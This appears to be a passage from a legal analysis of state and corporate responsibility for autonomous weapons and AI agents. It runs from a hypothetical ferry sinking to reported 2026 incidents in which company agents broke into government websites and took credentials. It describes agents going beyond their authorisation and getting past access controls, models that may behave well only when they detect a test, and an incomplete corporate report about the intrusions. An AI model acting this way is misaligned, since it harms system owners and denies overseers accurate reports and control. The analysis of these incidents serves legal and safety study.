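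It also does not cover situations caused by a state's neglect, even if the harm was accidental. Two First World War bombings resemble the ferry case because the victims were in neutral Switzerland. German airmen bombed La Chaux-de-Fonds in 1915, and a French airman bombed Porrentruy in 1917. The governments attributed the bombings to negligence and promised to punish the airmen and pay for the damage. In 1906, a bullet from rifle practice on a French warship fatally wounded an American officer as his ship entered a Chinese harbour. The United States accepted that the shooting was an accident but obtained reparation, arguing that the French officers should have stopped firing when the ship came into range.

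One of Article 23's two exclusions bars a state from relying on force majeure if its own conduct brought the situation about, alone or in combination with other factors. The International Law Commission explains that this exclusion applies only if the state's role was substantial. A state may still rely on force majeure if it contributed unwittingly and in good faith, and its contribution did not make the event any less unforeseen. State A would struggle to qualify because its engineers built the simulation in which the system learned to attack emitters, and its navy put the system beside a shipping route.

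The other exclusion applies if the state assumed the risk. Marques writes that a state that deploys AI-enabled cyber capabilities assumes responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. This is a sensible general principle, but it does not satisfy Article 23 by itself. According to the International Law Commission, a state must assume the risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. Switching on the system would not be enough, but State A would probably meet this condition if it had told neutral governments that it would answer for any damage its harbour defence did to their ships.

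Deeks reports that lawyers could disagree about whether the excuse covers an owner whose vehicles a hostile state hacked despite reasonable security. Some would allow it because the owner did nothing to bring about the attack. Others would say that anyone using autonomous weapons should foresee hacking. No hacker was involved in the sinking of the ferry, so State A would have to argue that its own system's behaviour was an unforeseen event.

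### Whether states can still claim surprise

That argument has become much harder to make, because a government that now fields an autonomous system can hardly say that nobody warned it. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, catalogued incidents by how deceptive an AI agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended. Some agents broke out of sandboxes, the closed environments where developers run them. On 30 September, at a hearing whose title began with "Rogue AI", METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee about patterns of risk across the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

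The incidents are weaker evidence of how often a weapon would go wrong, because they involved general-purpose AI agents and a catalogue of incidents does not give a failure rate. But to show that an event was foreseeable, State B needs to prove only that a reasonable government would have recognised the danger. The incidents and the maze experiments also show that systems already act on objectives of their own, which Buchan had placed in the future.

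State A could describe the event more narrowly and say that nobody had seen an air defence system attack ferries because of their radar. The International Law Commission's commentary makes this argument difficult, because an event counts as unforeseen only if it was neither foreseen nor "of an easily foreseeable kind". The relevant kind of event is an autonomous weapon attacking a civilian ship, and planners could foresee that without knowing what in the system's training might cause it. Likewise, a gas company can foresee that a leak may cause an explosion without knowing what will light the gas.

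The date also matters, because a court should judge a state by what it could have foreseen when it used the system. In 2015, a navy could have claimed more convincingly that it did not know a trained system might pursue the wrong objective, but it would still have known that a weapon beside a ferry route might hit a ferry.

### Duties before the weapon is in use

A state may break the law before its weapon harms anyone. Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state to review new weapons when it studies, develops or acquires them, and the duty extends to any new "means or method of warfare". Boutin argues that this phrase covers some military AI that is not itself a weapon, such as software that suggests targets.

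The Geneva Conventions add a duty to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Armed forces partly fulfil this duty by training their soldiers in the law. Boutin argues that a state must likewise design and train its algorithms in line with IHL, and must not adopt a system that cannot comply. Human rights law also obliges states to take active steps to protect people, and this duty can apply to technology that a company first developed for civilian use.

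Boutin calls this approach "compliance-by-design". States must consider their legal obligations throughout development, training and testing. If engineers find that a system cannot meet a legal requirement, the state must stop the project or change it so that people are involved enough to meet the requirement. A state that does neither can be responsible for a failure of diligence even if nobody has ever used the system. Attribution is easy at this stage because the state's own officials and engineers decide what to build or buy.

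The duty also covers systems that a state buys. Boutin writes that the state must ask the supplier how the system was developed and test it for compliance, and that neither commercial secrecy nor technical complexity removes this duty. Kwik found that individuals may benefit legally from not investigating their weapons, but Boutin's approach gives states the opposite incentive, because deliberate ignorance can itself be a breach.

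The approach has a weakness with learned objectives. Boutin writes that developers train systems against goals and values that programmers specify. But programmers do not specify what a system learns from its reward. Even if State A's engineers had written a lawful requirement, "attack only incoming missiles", and rewarded the system for meeting it, the system could still have learned to attack emitters. Compliance-by-design therefore has to cover the situations in the simulator and the later tests, as well as the written goals.

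Even if these early duties were breached, the families would be entitled to compensation only if State B showed that a proper review would have prevented the sinking. The causal link is clear if a test with one simulated ferry would have revealed the problem, but much weaker if even an excellent review would probably have missed it.

### What a review can show about a learned objective

Article 36 does not specify how confident a state must be before it approves a weapon. According to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report that Deeks quotes, a weapon might recognise a lawful target 30, 80 or 100% of the time in a test, and states would have to decide case by case what is good enough. A former adviser to the ICRC argues for a very high level of confidence, because people using an autonomous weapon must judge the lawfulness of an attack earlier than they otherwise would.

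An overall test score can be misleading when the problem is a learned objective. Suppose the harbour defence makes the right decision in every test except those with a harmless emitter, such as a ferry, which it always attacks. If none of the tests includes a harmless emitter, it scores 100%. If one test in 1,000 does, it scores 99.9%, which would satisfy a reviewer who requires 99%. The reviewer needs a separate score for neutral ships, because the overall score depends mostly on how many of them the testers included.

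Tests with no failures are informative if they cover the right cases. If the system attacks none of 300 simulated neutral ships, and those ships are a fair sample of the neutral ships it will meet, a statistician can be 95% confident that it would attack no more than about 1% of them. But 1% is still far too high near a busy ferry route, and the calculation does not apply to ships that differ from the sample in ways that affect the system's decisions to attack.

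A further problem is that some AI models may behave differently when they detect a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same sort will produce more good results without making the model any safer.

The *Risk Report* that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026 illustrates how uncertain developers remain about misalignment, which occurs when a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. The company judged it very unlikely that its models had severe misalignment that was both unknown and pervasive. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claimed instead that the expected harm was low. The report's stated limitations include the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent misalignment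 is harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These are acknowledged uncertainties, not measurements of how often models behave differently when tested.

Outside reviewers can check such judgments only as far as their access allows. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Their engagement predated an Anthropic announcement about independent evaluators, and they did not have the access to information that the announcement described. They expect future reviews to have different terms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed none.

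A navy that approves a weapon after reading only the manufacturer's account has a similarly narrow basis for its decision, which supports Boutin's view that states must test the systems they buy. But even with better access, states would have no agreed test to use. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to do well on that benchmark.

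This evidence applies only partly to the harbour defence. A system that only tracks objects and fires missiles has far fewer possible actions than a general-purpose model, so engineers can test it more completely. But it can behave differently in a test without recognising that it is being tested. For example, if simulated radar signals are cleaner than real ones, the system may have learned a rule that works only on clean signals. Limited capabilities may also prevent a misaligned language model from causing a catastrophe, but State A has already equipped its system with missiles.

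### The ferry, tested well and tested badly

Suppose first that State A tested the system thoroughly. Its engineers simulated thousands of neutral ships with their radars on, held trials at sea and had another team look for failures. The system spared every civilian ship in these tests. But it had learned to attack when it detected a rare pattern that two overlapping radars can produce, which no test had included. The system sinks the ferry because the ferry produces this pattern.

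In the other version, the engineers ran just as many tests, but none included a neutral ship. The system had learned to attack every radar emitter, and it sank the first ferry that came within range.

| Standard | Thorough testing | No neutral ship in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Breach | Breach |
| Intention to attack State B or civilians | No breach | No breach |
| Objective reasonableness | Probably no breach, if it was also reasonable to fire without a human check | Breach |
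| Abundance of caution | No breach only if the tests justified very high confidence and State A carried out the additional checks | Breach |
| Buchan's test for the ban on force | No breach if a reasonable state would not have foreseen an attack on such a ship | Breach |

The quality of the testing does not matter under strict liability or a requirement of intent. Under the other standards, State A's position is very weak if it never tested the system with a neutral ship. Civilian ships are so common near a harbour that leaving them out of the tests would be unreasonable, and on Buchan's view the lack of testing makes the attack foreseeable. Force majeure would not excuse State A, because the situation resulted from its own neglect.

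Thorough testing gives State A a serious defence to a claim that it violated the ban on force. It helps less under the IHL duty of precaution, because a person had time to check the ferry. If State A could have required an operator to approve attacks on slow ships without weakening its protection against missiles, it probably breached that duty despite the tests. On the objective reading of distinction that Gaeta and Bo favour, State A also breached the ban on attacking civilians.

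A plea of force majeure is most likely to succeed if the rule imposes strict liability and State A tested the system thoroughly. State A could then argue that it contributed to the sinking only unwittingly and in good faith. But it would also have to show that sparing the ferry was materially impossible, and a human check would have made it possible. If State A left the system running and the system sank another ferry, State A could not claim to be surprised. Deeks writes that after such an error a reasonable state would deactivate its vehicles and test them thoroughly again.

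In the harsher version, where the system ignores a recall order, State A would also need to show that it had tested whether the system stops when told to. A test with no active emitter would not have been enough, because the system had learned to continue only while one was active.

State B may not know which version of events is true. International law has no uniform rule on who must prove what, but Deeks would put the burden of proof on the state that deployed the system. State A would then have to disclose what its tests included, and perhaps let State B examine forensic data from the system. A navy at war may prefer to pay compensation rather than show another government, and perhaps its enemy, which radar signals its harbour defence system attacks.

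## 2026: companies' AI agents enter other countries' systems

Companies build and run most capable AI systems. In June 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, entered an Australian government website while the American company OpenAI was training and testing its models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called this the first known time an AI agent had hacked a government website. The intrusion came from another country, but no government appears to have been behind it.

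### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The model was for internal use and lacked the safety measures of OpenAI's public products. When it could not find the figure, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with statistics on Australia's public health insurance.

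This happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in eastern Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent obtained both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

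The direct effects were small. The portal holds totals for researchers, and OpenAI said that its agents had taken no records about individual patients. OpenAI also notified the government that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reports that the model took login credentials and internal files, and left its own files behind.

OpenAI named three other agencies whose sites its agents had accessed. The agents took system settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and survey totals from Victoria's health department. They tried to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare but apparently downloaded only public material. By October the count had risen to at least five government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

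OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing old training runs after its agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) counts 84 days from the entry to the notice, 54 of them before OpenAI discovered it.

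The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Stone points out that OpenAI had lobbyists in Australia and knew how to reach ministers. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but should have made contact much sooner. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

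Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion in late September, while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response, and promised a taskforce of outside experts to propose better reporting rules. The government ordered its departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

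The prime minister's department also examined the government's performance. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, designed for malicious cyberattacks, did not suit this new kind of incident. As a result, officials were slow to consider the wider policy questions.

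On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator with the power to penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Albanese said the incident had minor direct implications but was "completely unacceptable".

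### An assigned task and unauthorised means

In the ferry case, the harbour defence pursued an objective that nobody had given it. OpenAI did give its agent a harmless goal, but nobody chose the agent's readiness to get past another organisation's access controls to achieve that goal. An engineer could describe the learned objective as "find the figure", without the condition "if the owner of the data allows it".

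This description is inferred from the agents' behaviour, and a single intrusion would be weak evidence for it. But a one-off fault is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI's agents did similar things at several agencies, and the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents.

Anthropic's incidents arose from tests of its Claude models' hacking skills. The company disclosed three on 30 July and a fourth by early September. The models were running without their usual safeguards. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they entered real organisations' systems. Forkast reports that Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and that six of those runs were involved. That is about one run in 23,500, but it doesn't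 measure how often a model with internet access would misbehave, since that depends on how many of the runs had access.

In July Anthropic considered the events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But in September it published an alignment assessment in which it concluded that the behaviour was misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic also engaged METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and employees.

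The later explanation is less favourable to the company. If a model had no way of knowing that its targets were real, correcting the network settings would solve most of the problem. But if it tends to disregard signs that its targets are real, it may do so again in another setting. Under either explanation, people contributed to what happened, since they set up the connection and chose to run the models without safeguards.

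Google and Meta have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Why the intrusion was not an American act

The ILC Articles concern the responsibility of states, so OpenAI cannot be responsible under them. Australia could hold the United States responsible for the agent's intrusion only if one of the rules of attribution applied. Because OpenAI is a private company and not a state organ, the only rules that could apply are Articles 5, 8 and 11.

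Article 5 would apply only if US law had given OpenAI some governmental authority and the company had been using that authority at the time. Looking up medicine spending as a training exercise is not a governmental function, and neither is selling software to the US government. The result could be different if, as in Haataja's example, a law had authorised the company to carry out a cyber operation and the agent had entered the portal during that operation.

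Article 8 requires that the state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. The US government can regulate OpenAI, as it can any other company in the country. If paying for, equipping and training the contras did not amount to effective control of their abuses, the power to regulate a company falls far short of such control. Stone also reports that OpenAI's agents tried to intrude into US government sites, which would be unlikely if Washington had been directing them.

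The intrusion could still be attributed to the United States after the event only through adoption under Article 11. The United States would have to identify the intrusion and accept it as its own. If American officials obtained the files from OpenAI and announced that they would keep and use them, Australia might be able to argue that the United States had done so. Expressing regret, defending the company's reputation or helping with the investigation would not be enough. The United States does not appear to have adopted the intrusion.

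None of these conclusions depends on how autonomous the agent was. If an OpenAI employee had broken into the portal by hand to finish a research project, the intrusion would not have counted as an act of the United States either. To bring a claim against the United States, Australia would have to show that the US government had breached a duty of its own.

### Fumes, mines and the duty to prevent harm

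That duty is due diligence, which obliges a state to take reasonable measures against harm that others cause from its territory or under its jurisdiction. One of its main sources is a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia. In the early twentieth century, the smelter released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to arbitration.

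The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938 for damage since 1932. In 1941 it held that no state has the right to "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause injury by fumes in another, when the consequences are serious and the injury is shown by clear and convincing evidence. It also imposed rules on how the smelter could operate. Canada had to make sure that the company followed them, even though the government had not produced the fumes. The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for damage.

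The Corfu Channel judgment of 1949 is the main authority on what a state must know. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because Albania controlled the waters. But Britain could not search Albania for evidence, so the court let it rely on inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt. The court found that Albania had watched the strait so closely that the mines could not have been laid without its knowledge.

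Later courts extended the duty to what a state should have known. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added in 2011 that states may have to take more care as knowledge improves, and must take more care with riskier activities.

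In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm, separate from its articles on state responsibility. The prevention articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another country, such as running a chemical plant or a dam. This includes a low probability of disastrous harm. Under the articles, the state must require prior authorisation for the activity, base its decision on an assessment of the risk, and warn and consult the countries that might be harmed. In an emergency it must notify them without delay, by the fastest means it has. The articles are not a treaty, and only parts of them clearly reflect customary law.

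An email sent to a public inbox 30 days after discovery would fall well short of that standard for emergencies. But the standard applies to the state, and no public evidence shows that the US government knew about the Medicare intrusion in August. Even OpenAI did not know about the intrusion while it was happening in June, so the government could not have stopped it then.

Australia would also have difficulty showing the required harm. The 2001 articles cover only harm from an activity's "physical consequences", and copying statistics has none. The harm must also be significant. The International Law Commission sets that threshold fairly low, above what is detectable, but it is doubtful that the copying meets even that.

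### Whether the duty binds states online

Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, but listed this as a voluntary norm.

The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general duty of this kind. The United Kingdom took a similar view of a specific rule for cyberspace, and Israel has also expressed doubts. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and the African Union consider the duty binding and are part of the majority that Talita Dias found.

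The disagreement is about how customary law develops. Supporters argue that a general rule already covers every activity on a state's territory, so no one has to prove it again for computers. The Corfu Channel judgment supports them, because the court relied on general principles and did not look for a custom about warning ships of mines. Opponents answer that the internet is different because data crosses many countries in a fraction of a second and governments could not monitor it all without mass surveillance. This is a good reason to ask less of states that an attack merely passes through, but it gives little reason to excuse a state where a large company trains the system on its own computers, because the government knows where that company is and can regulate it.

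The two governments in the Medicare case have taken different positions in general terms. Australia has said that a state should take reasonable steps to stop an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and can stop it. But a private company's agent does not commit an internationally wrongful act, so even Australia's wording might not cover the intrusion. The Tallinn Manual avoids this problem because its test is whether an operation affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences. Albanese described the implications as minor, which would make the second condition hard to meet.

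The company's home government is therefore among the governments that deny the rule. The duty would matter most for the United States, because many of the leading AI developers are American, but it is least secure there.

### Whether states must already regulate catastrophic AI risk

In 2025, some international lawyers argued that existing law already obliges states to regulate AI that could cause a catastrophe. The argument has four steps:

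1. A state must take reasonable measures against serious harm to other countries from private activities on its territory.
2. The duty covers a small probability of disastrous harm.
3. Developers and scientists have warned governments that advanced AI carries such a risk.
4. A state with leading developers on its territory must therefore regulate them.

The International Court of Justice strengthened the first step in July 2025 with its advisory opinion on climate change. It said that a state can be responsible for failing to use laws and regulation to limit emissions by private companies under its jurisdiction. The state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, rather than for the emissions as if they were its own conduct. A claim about AI companies would have to work the same way.

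The comparison is less helpful for the third step. In the climate case, the court could rely on decades of scientific assessments that governments had approved. But AI researchers disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, so a government could accept that the risk deserves study and still deny that anyone has established it.

The 2026 incidents partly fill this gap. They show that agents from several companies have entered other people's systems without permission, so governments can no longer call this speculation. But the harm so far has been small, and these intrusions may be too minor to trigger the duty. The evidence is weaker for catastrophes, which clearly would trigger it.

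The last step also overstates what the law can provide. Due diligence normally lets the state choose its means, so it does not settle whether a government must license developers, cap their computing power or make them buy insurance. Its procedural requirements are stricter. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road beside a river it shares with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental risk. The Court reached this conclusion even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. By analogy, a state that never required anyone to assess the danger of a frontier AI project would be easier to criticise than one that chose light regulation.

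The United States could cite a 2025 California law, because international law treats the laws of a country's states or provinces as the country's own conduct. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain critical incidents within 15 days. But it covers loss of control over a model mainly when that causes death or injury, so it probably would not have required a report about Medicare.

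The argument is therefore convincing for a minimum set of duties. States that accept that due diligence applies online should find out what their developers' systems do, require developers to report serious incidents, and warn the countries affected. The argument does not show that present law requires any of the stricter measures its supporters often want.

### When a government runs the test

Attribution is much easier when a government runs the model. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. As in Anthropic's tests, the model was running without its safeguards, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

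The institute is part of a British government department, so Article 4 attributes its staff's conduct to the United Kingdom. This does not require proof that the government instructed or controlled a company. As with the borrowed harbour defence, it does not matter who built the system.

The incident falls between the ferry case and the case of the naval system that leaves its laboratory. Nobody in the institute chose a target, so Gaeta's argument about people who launch an attack does not fit exactly. But officials performing a public function switched the model on and gave it internet access, whereas the engineers in the naval laboratory had overlooked an open connection. Boutin's test is also easy to meet, because the officials' decisions contributed directly to the incident. A court would probably treat the model's actions as the United Kingdom's.

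If the affected systems were abroad, the state where they were located would still have to identify a rule that the United Kingdom had broken. The ban on intervention in another state's affairs covers only coercion, so it would not cover an unauthorised entry that puts no pressure on anyone. That leaves the argument that the entry violated the state's sovereignty. France treats another state's unauthorised entry into French computer systems as a possible violation of sovereignty, but the United Kingdom has denied since 2018 that sovereignty creates a separate rule of this kind for cyberspace. An affected state could therefore consider a minor intrusion unlawful even though the United Kingdom did not.

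In the Medicare case, the agent's private ownership is only one of the obstacles to a claim. If an American government laboratory had been running OpenAI's agent, Australia could have attributed the intrusion to the United States. But the intrusion might still not have breached international law, because governments have long spied on each other without agreeing that spying as such is unlawful.

### Prosecuting or suing the company

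Australia can also use its own law, and is better placed to do so than the families of the ferry passengers because a company has no state immunity. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, called for OpenAI to be prosecuted.

The lawyer Blaine Hattie explained there why a conviction would be difficult. The relevant offence could be unauthorised access to restricted data, which requires intention and knowledge. Software has no legal personality and cannot have either, so prosecutors would have to prove that the company or a person in it had both. Australian law allows a court to infer a company's intention from a culture that encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking. However, an employee, agent or officer must ordinarily have committed the forbidden act, and courts have not settled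 whether an AI agent is an "agent" in this sense.

The government's review suggested an offence of failure to prevent. A company would be guilty if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone wanted the intrusion. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. As with a state's due diligence, the parties would mostly argue in court about which steps were reasonable. Walsh thinks disconnecting the computer from the internet is an obvious one.

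The damages in a civil case like this may be too small to matter. Stone asked how much staff time the investigation had taken and whether the government had needed outside help, and nobody could tell him. Even if Australia recovered the cost of every hour of overtime, the sum would mean little to a company spending more than $500,000 a day to review its records for further incidents.

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues that three changes would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. A company cannot pay for a true catastrophe, because the damage would exceed its assets and insurance coverage. In a 2024 article, Weil therefore proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from the same danger, even if the company acted without malice.

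Suppose a company's work has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, and the company and its insurers could pay at most $1 trillion. The company can ignore the other $9 trillion, an expected cost of $900 million a year, because it would never have to pay it. If the same work also leads to nine smaller accidents a year, charging the company an extra $100 million for each would make it bear that cost in advance.

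Under this calculation, a harmless intrusion might justify a large award if it reveals a weakness that could also lead to disaster. But the court would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can do reliably, and an estimate that is ten times too high would make the award ten times too high. A legislature could instead set fixed penalties for each type of incident, which would be cruder but easier to predict.

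Either approach depends on somebody finding out about the incident. Stone notes that the developers hold almost all the evidence and argues that the law should require disclosure. A company that faces heavy damages for every intrusion it reports has a reason to report fewer, so Weil's approach needs a reporting duty with penalties for failing to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

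### Whether "rogue" is an excuse

News reports commonly called OpenAI's agent "rogue", and the company described its behaviour as misaligned. Dana McKay of RMIT University called that description "a bit disingenuous, because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles". Her criticism applies even more to "rogue", which suggests an employee who has secretly turned against a blameless employer.

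McKay is right to look for the cause in choices people made. OpenAI rewarded its models for completing difficult tasks, and it ran this one without the safeguards of its public products. Stone cites a New York Times report that employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not monitoring tests properly. But "programmed" is not quite accurate. A company can train a model to be persistent and fail to teach it where to stop, and no programmer wrote an instruction to break into a health portal.

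Whether the word works as an excuse depends on the legal test. It describes a real defence to a charge of intentional hacking, because OpenAI did not intend the intrusion. It is not a defence to a charge of carelessness and may even support that charge, since a company that knows its models can disregard limits has more reason to contain them. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

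A government could misuse the word "rogue" in the same way. If the United Kingdom called Claude Mythos 5 rogue, its own officials' test would still be attributable to it. If a private developer's home state called a system rogue, that would only raise the question of what the state had done about a danger it knew of.

### Where the gap for states lies

The most serious gap is between what a company knows and what its government knows. OpenAI had identified the Medicare intrusion by 11 August. If American law had required it to report such incidents to the government within three days, and the government had passed the report on at once, Australia could have learned of the intrusion 27 days earlier. Without that requirement, the United States can say that it did not know, and a state's duty of due diligence depends on what it knows. States therefore have the same incentive as the officers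 in Kwik's model not to ask too many questions.

The rule on what a state should have known limits this incentive, and it has become stricter in practice since July 2026. A government that has read the companies' disclosures can hardly claim surprise when another agent enters a foreign system. But it may still owe other states nothing for the many intrusions that are each too minor to meet the threshold of serious or significant harm, even if more than 100 organisations have a complaint against the same company.

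The responsibility gap could remain even if the harm were greater. Suppose an AI agent from a small American company shuts down an Australian hospital's computers, and patients die. The United States had required the company to assess the risks and report incidents, and the company had complied. On these facts, the agent's conduct is not attributable to the United States, which has probably met its duty of care. The families could sue the company, but it may have few assets and no insurance.

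The International Law Commission addressed this problem for other hazardous activities in 2006, when it recommended that states make operators liable without proof of fault, require them to carry insurance or other financial security, and provide further funds if that is not enough. These principles cover harm from physical consequences, which might include deaths in a hospital but not stolen data. Because they are not binding, a state could lawfully ignore them, and the patients' families could be left with a judgment against a bankrupt company.

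## 2014 to November 2026: what states have agreed about responsibility for autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

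The first meetings were informal. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2016, and the group is open to all of them. The group cannot make law, but its members, including the United States, Russia and China, have agreed on several statements about responsibility.

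### The 2019 principles and the 2022 report

The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's parties endorsed all 11 that November. Under one principle, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Another calls for accountability through a responsible human chain of command. States also agreed not to anthropomorphise the technology when making policy, which is in tension with Pacholska's idea of treating a weapon as an agent of the state.

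A human is not necessarily accountable just because a machine cannot be. Matthias and Sparrow also thought that machines could not bear responsibility, and they concluded that sometimes nobody is responsible. The principle makes more sense as an instruction to states to organise their forces so that a person remains responsible.

These principles mostly concern people. The GGE on LAWS (2022) addressed states in a report on its meetings of March and July 2022, noting that a state is responsible for all its internationally wrongful acts, including those that involve these weapons. This statement applies Article 1 of the ILC Articles to autonomous weapons. State B could cite it if State A blamed software for the sinking of the ferry, but State B would still have to prove that the sinking was wrongful.

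### Three clauses on accountability

In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to write the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) restated this mandate. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a single draft, known as the rolling text, as states commented. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July 2026 and a revision of 3 September, the day before the group adopted its final report.

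The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), in the version of 18 December that states discussed the following March, includes these provisions on accountability:

1. States, parties to armed conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about LAWS, in accordance with international law, because responsibility cannot pass to machines. States should consider this across the weapon's whole life cycle.
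2. States must ensure individual accountability in accordance with their IHL obligations, including by operating the systems within a responsible human chain of command and control.
3. Further measures are meant to promote human responsibility and reduce the risk of unintended engagements.

The opening clause covers "decisions", whereas the 1907 Hague Convention made a state responsible for "all acts" of its armed forces. State A could argue that it decided to switch on a missile defence but not to sink a ferry. That argument should fail because the clause refers to applicable international law and so leaves the ordinary rules of attribution in place. The mention of the life cycle helps State B more because it directs attention to the engineers who built the simulator and the officials who accepted the system.

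The duty to ensure individual accountability goes no further than existing IHL, so State A would not have to punish an engineer who carelessly left neutral ships out of the simulation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but argued that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

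In September, in den Bosch weakened some of the draft's closing paragraphs, apparently including those on accountability. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said he had changed two of them to reflect states' different obligations under IHL, and had also cut one down to its essentials so that it did not interfere in states' internal matters.

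The third clause comes closest to the ferry case. Under the Pentagon's definition, the sinking is an unintended engagement whatever its cause. But reducing the risk of such attacks does not decide who is responsible for them. After the group adopted its report, France said that putting accountability into practice still needed work.

### Human control and predictability

The draft of July 2026 also required human judgement and control, and listed four measures for doing so. Earlier drafts had called for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, which allows arrangements to differ between operations. Italy said after the adoption that people could exercise control directly or indirectly. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

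On that reading, State A could say that its officers controlled the harbour defence by limiting where and when it could attack. Those limits would not have stopped it from attacking the ferry, and neither would the control before activation that Filler favours.

Other provisions of the July draft deal more directly with a system's behaviour. In its ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the Red Cross urged states to keep three of them:

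| Provision in the July draft | What it would mean for the harbour defence |
|---|---|
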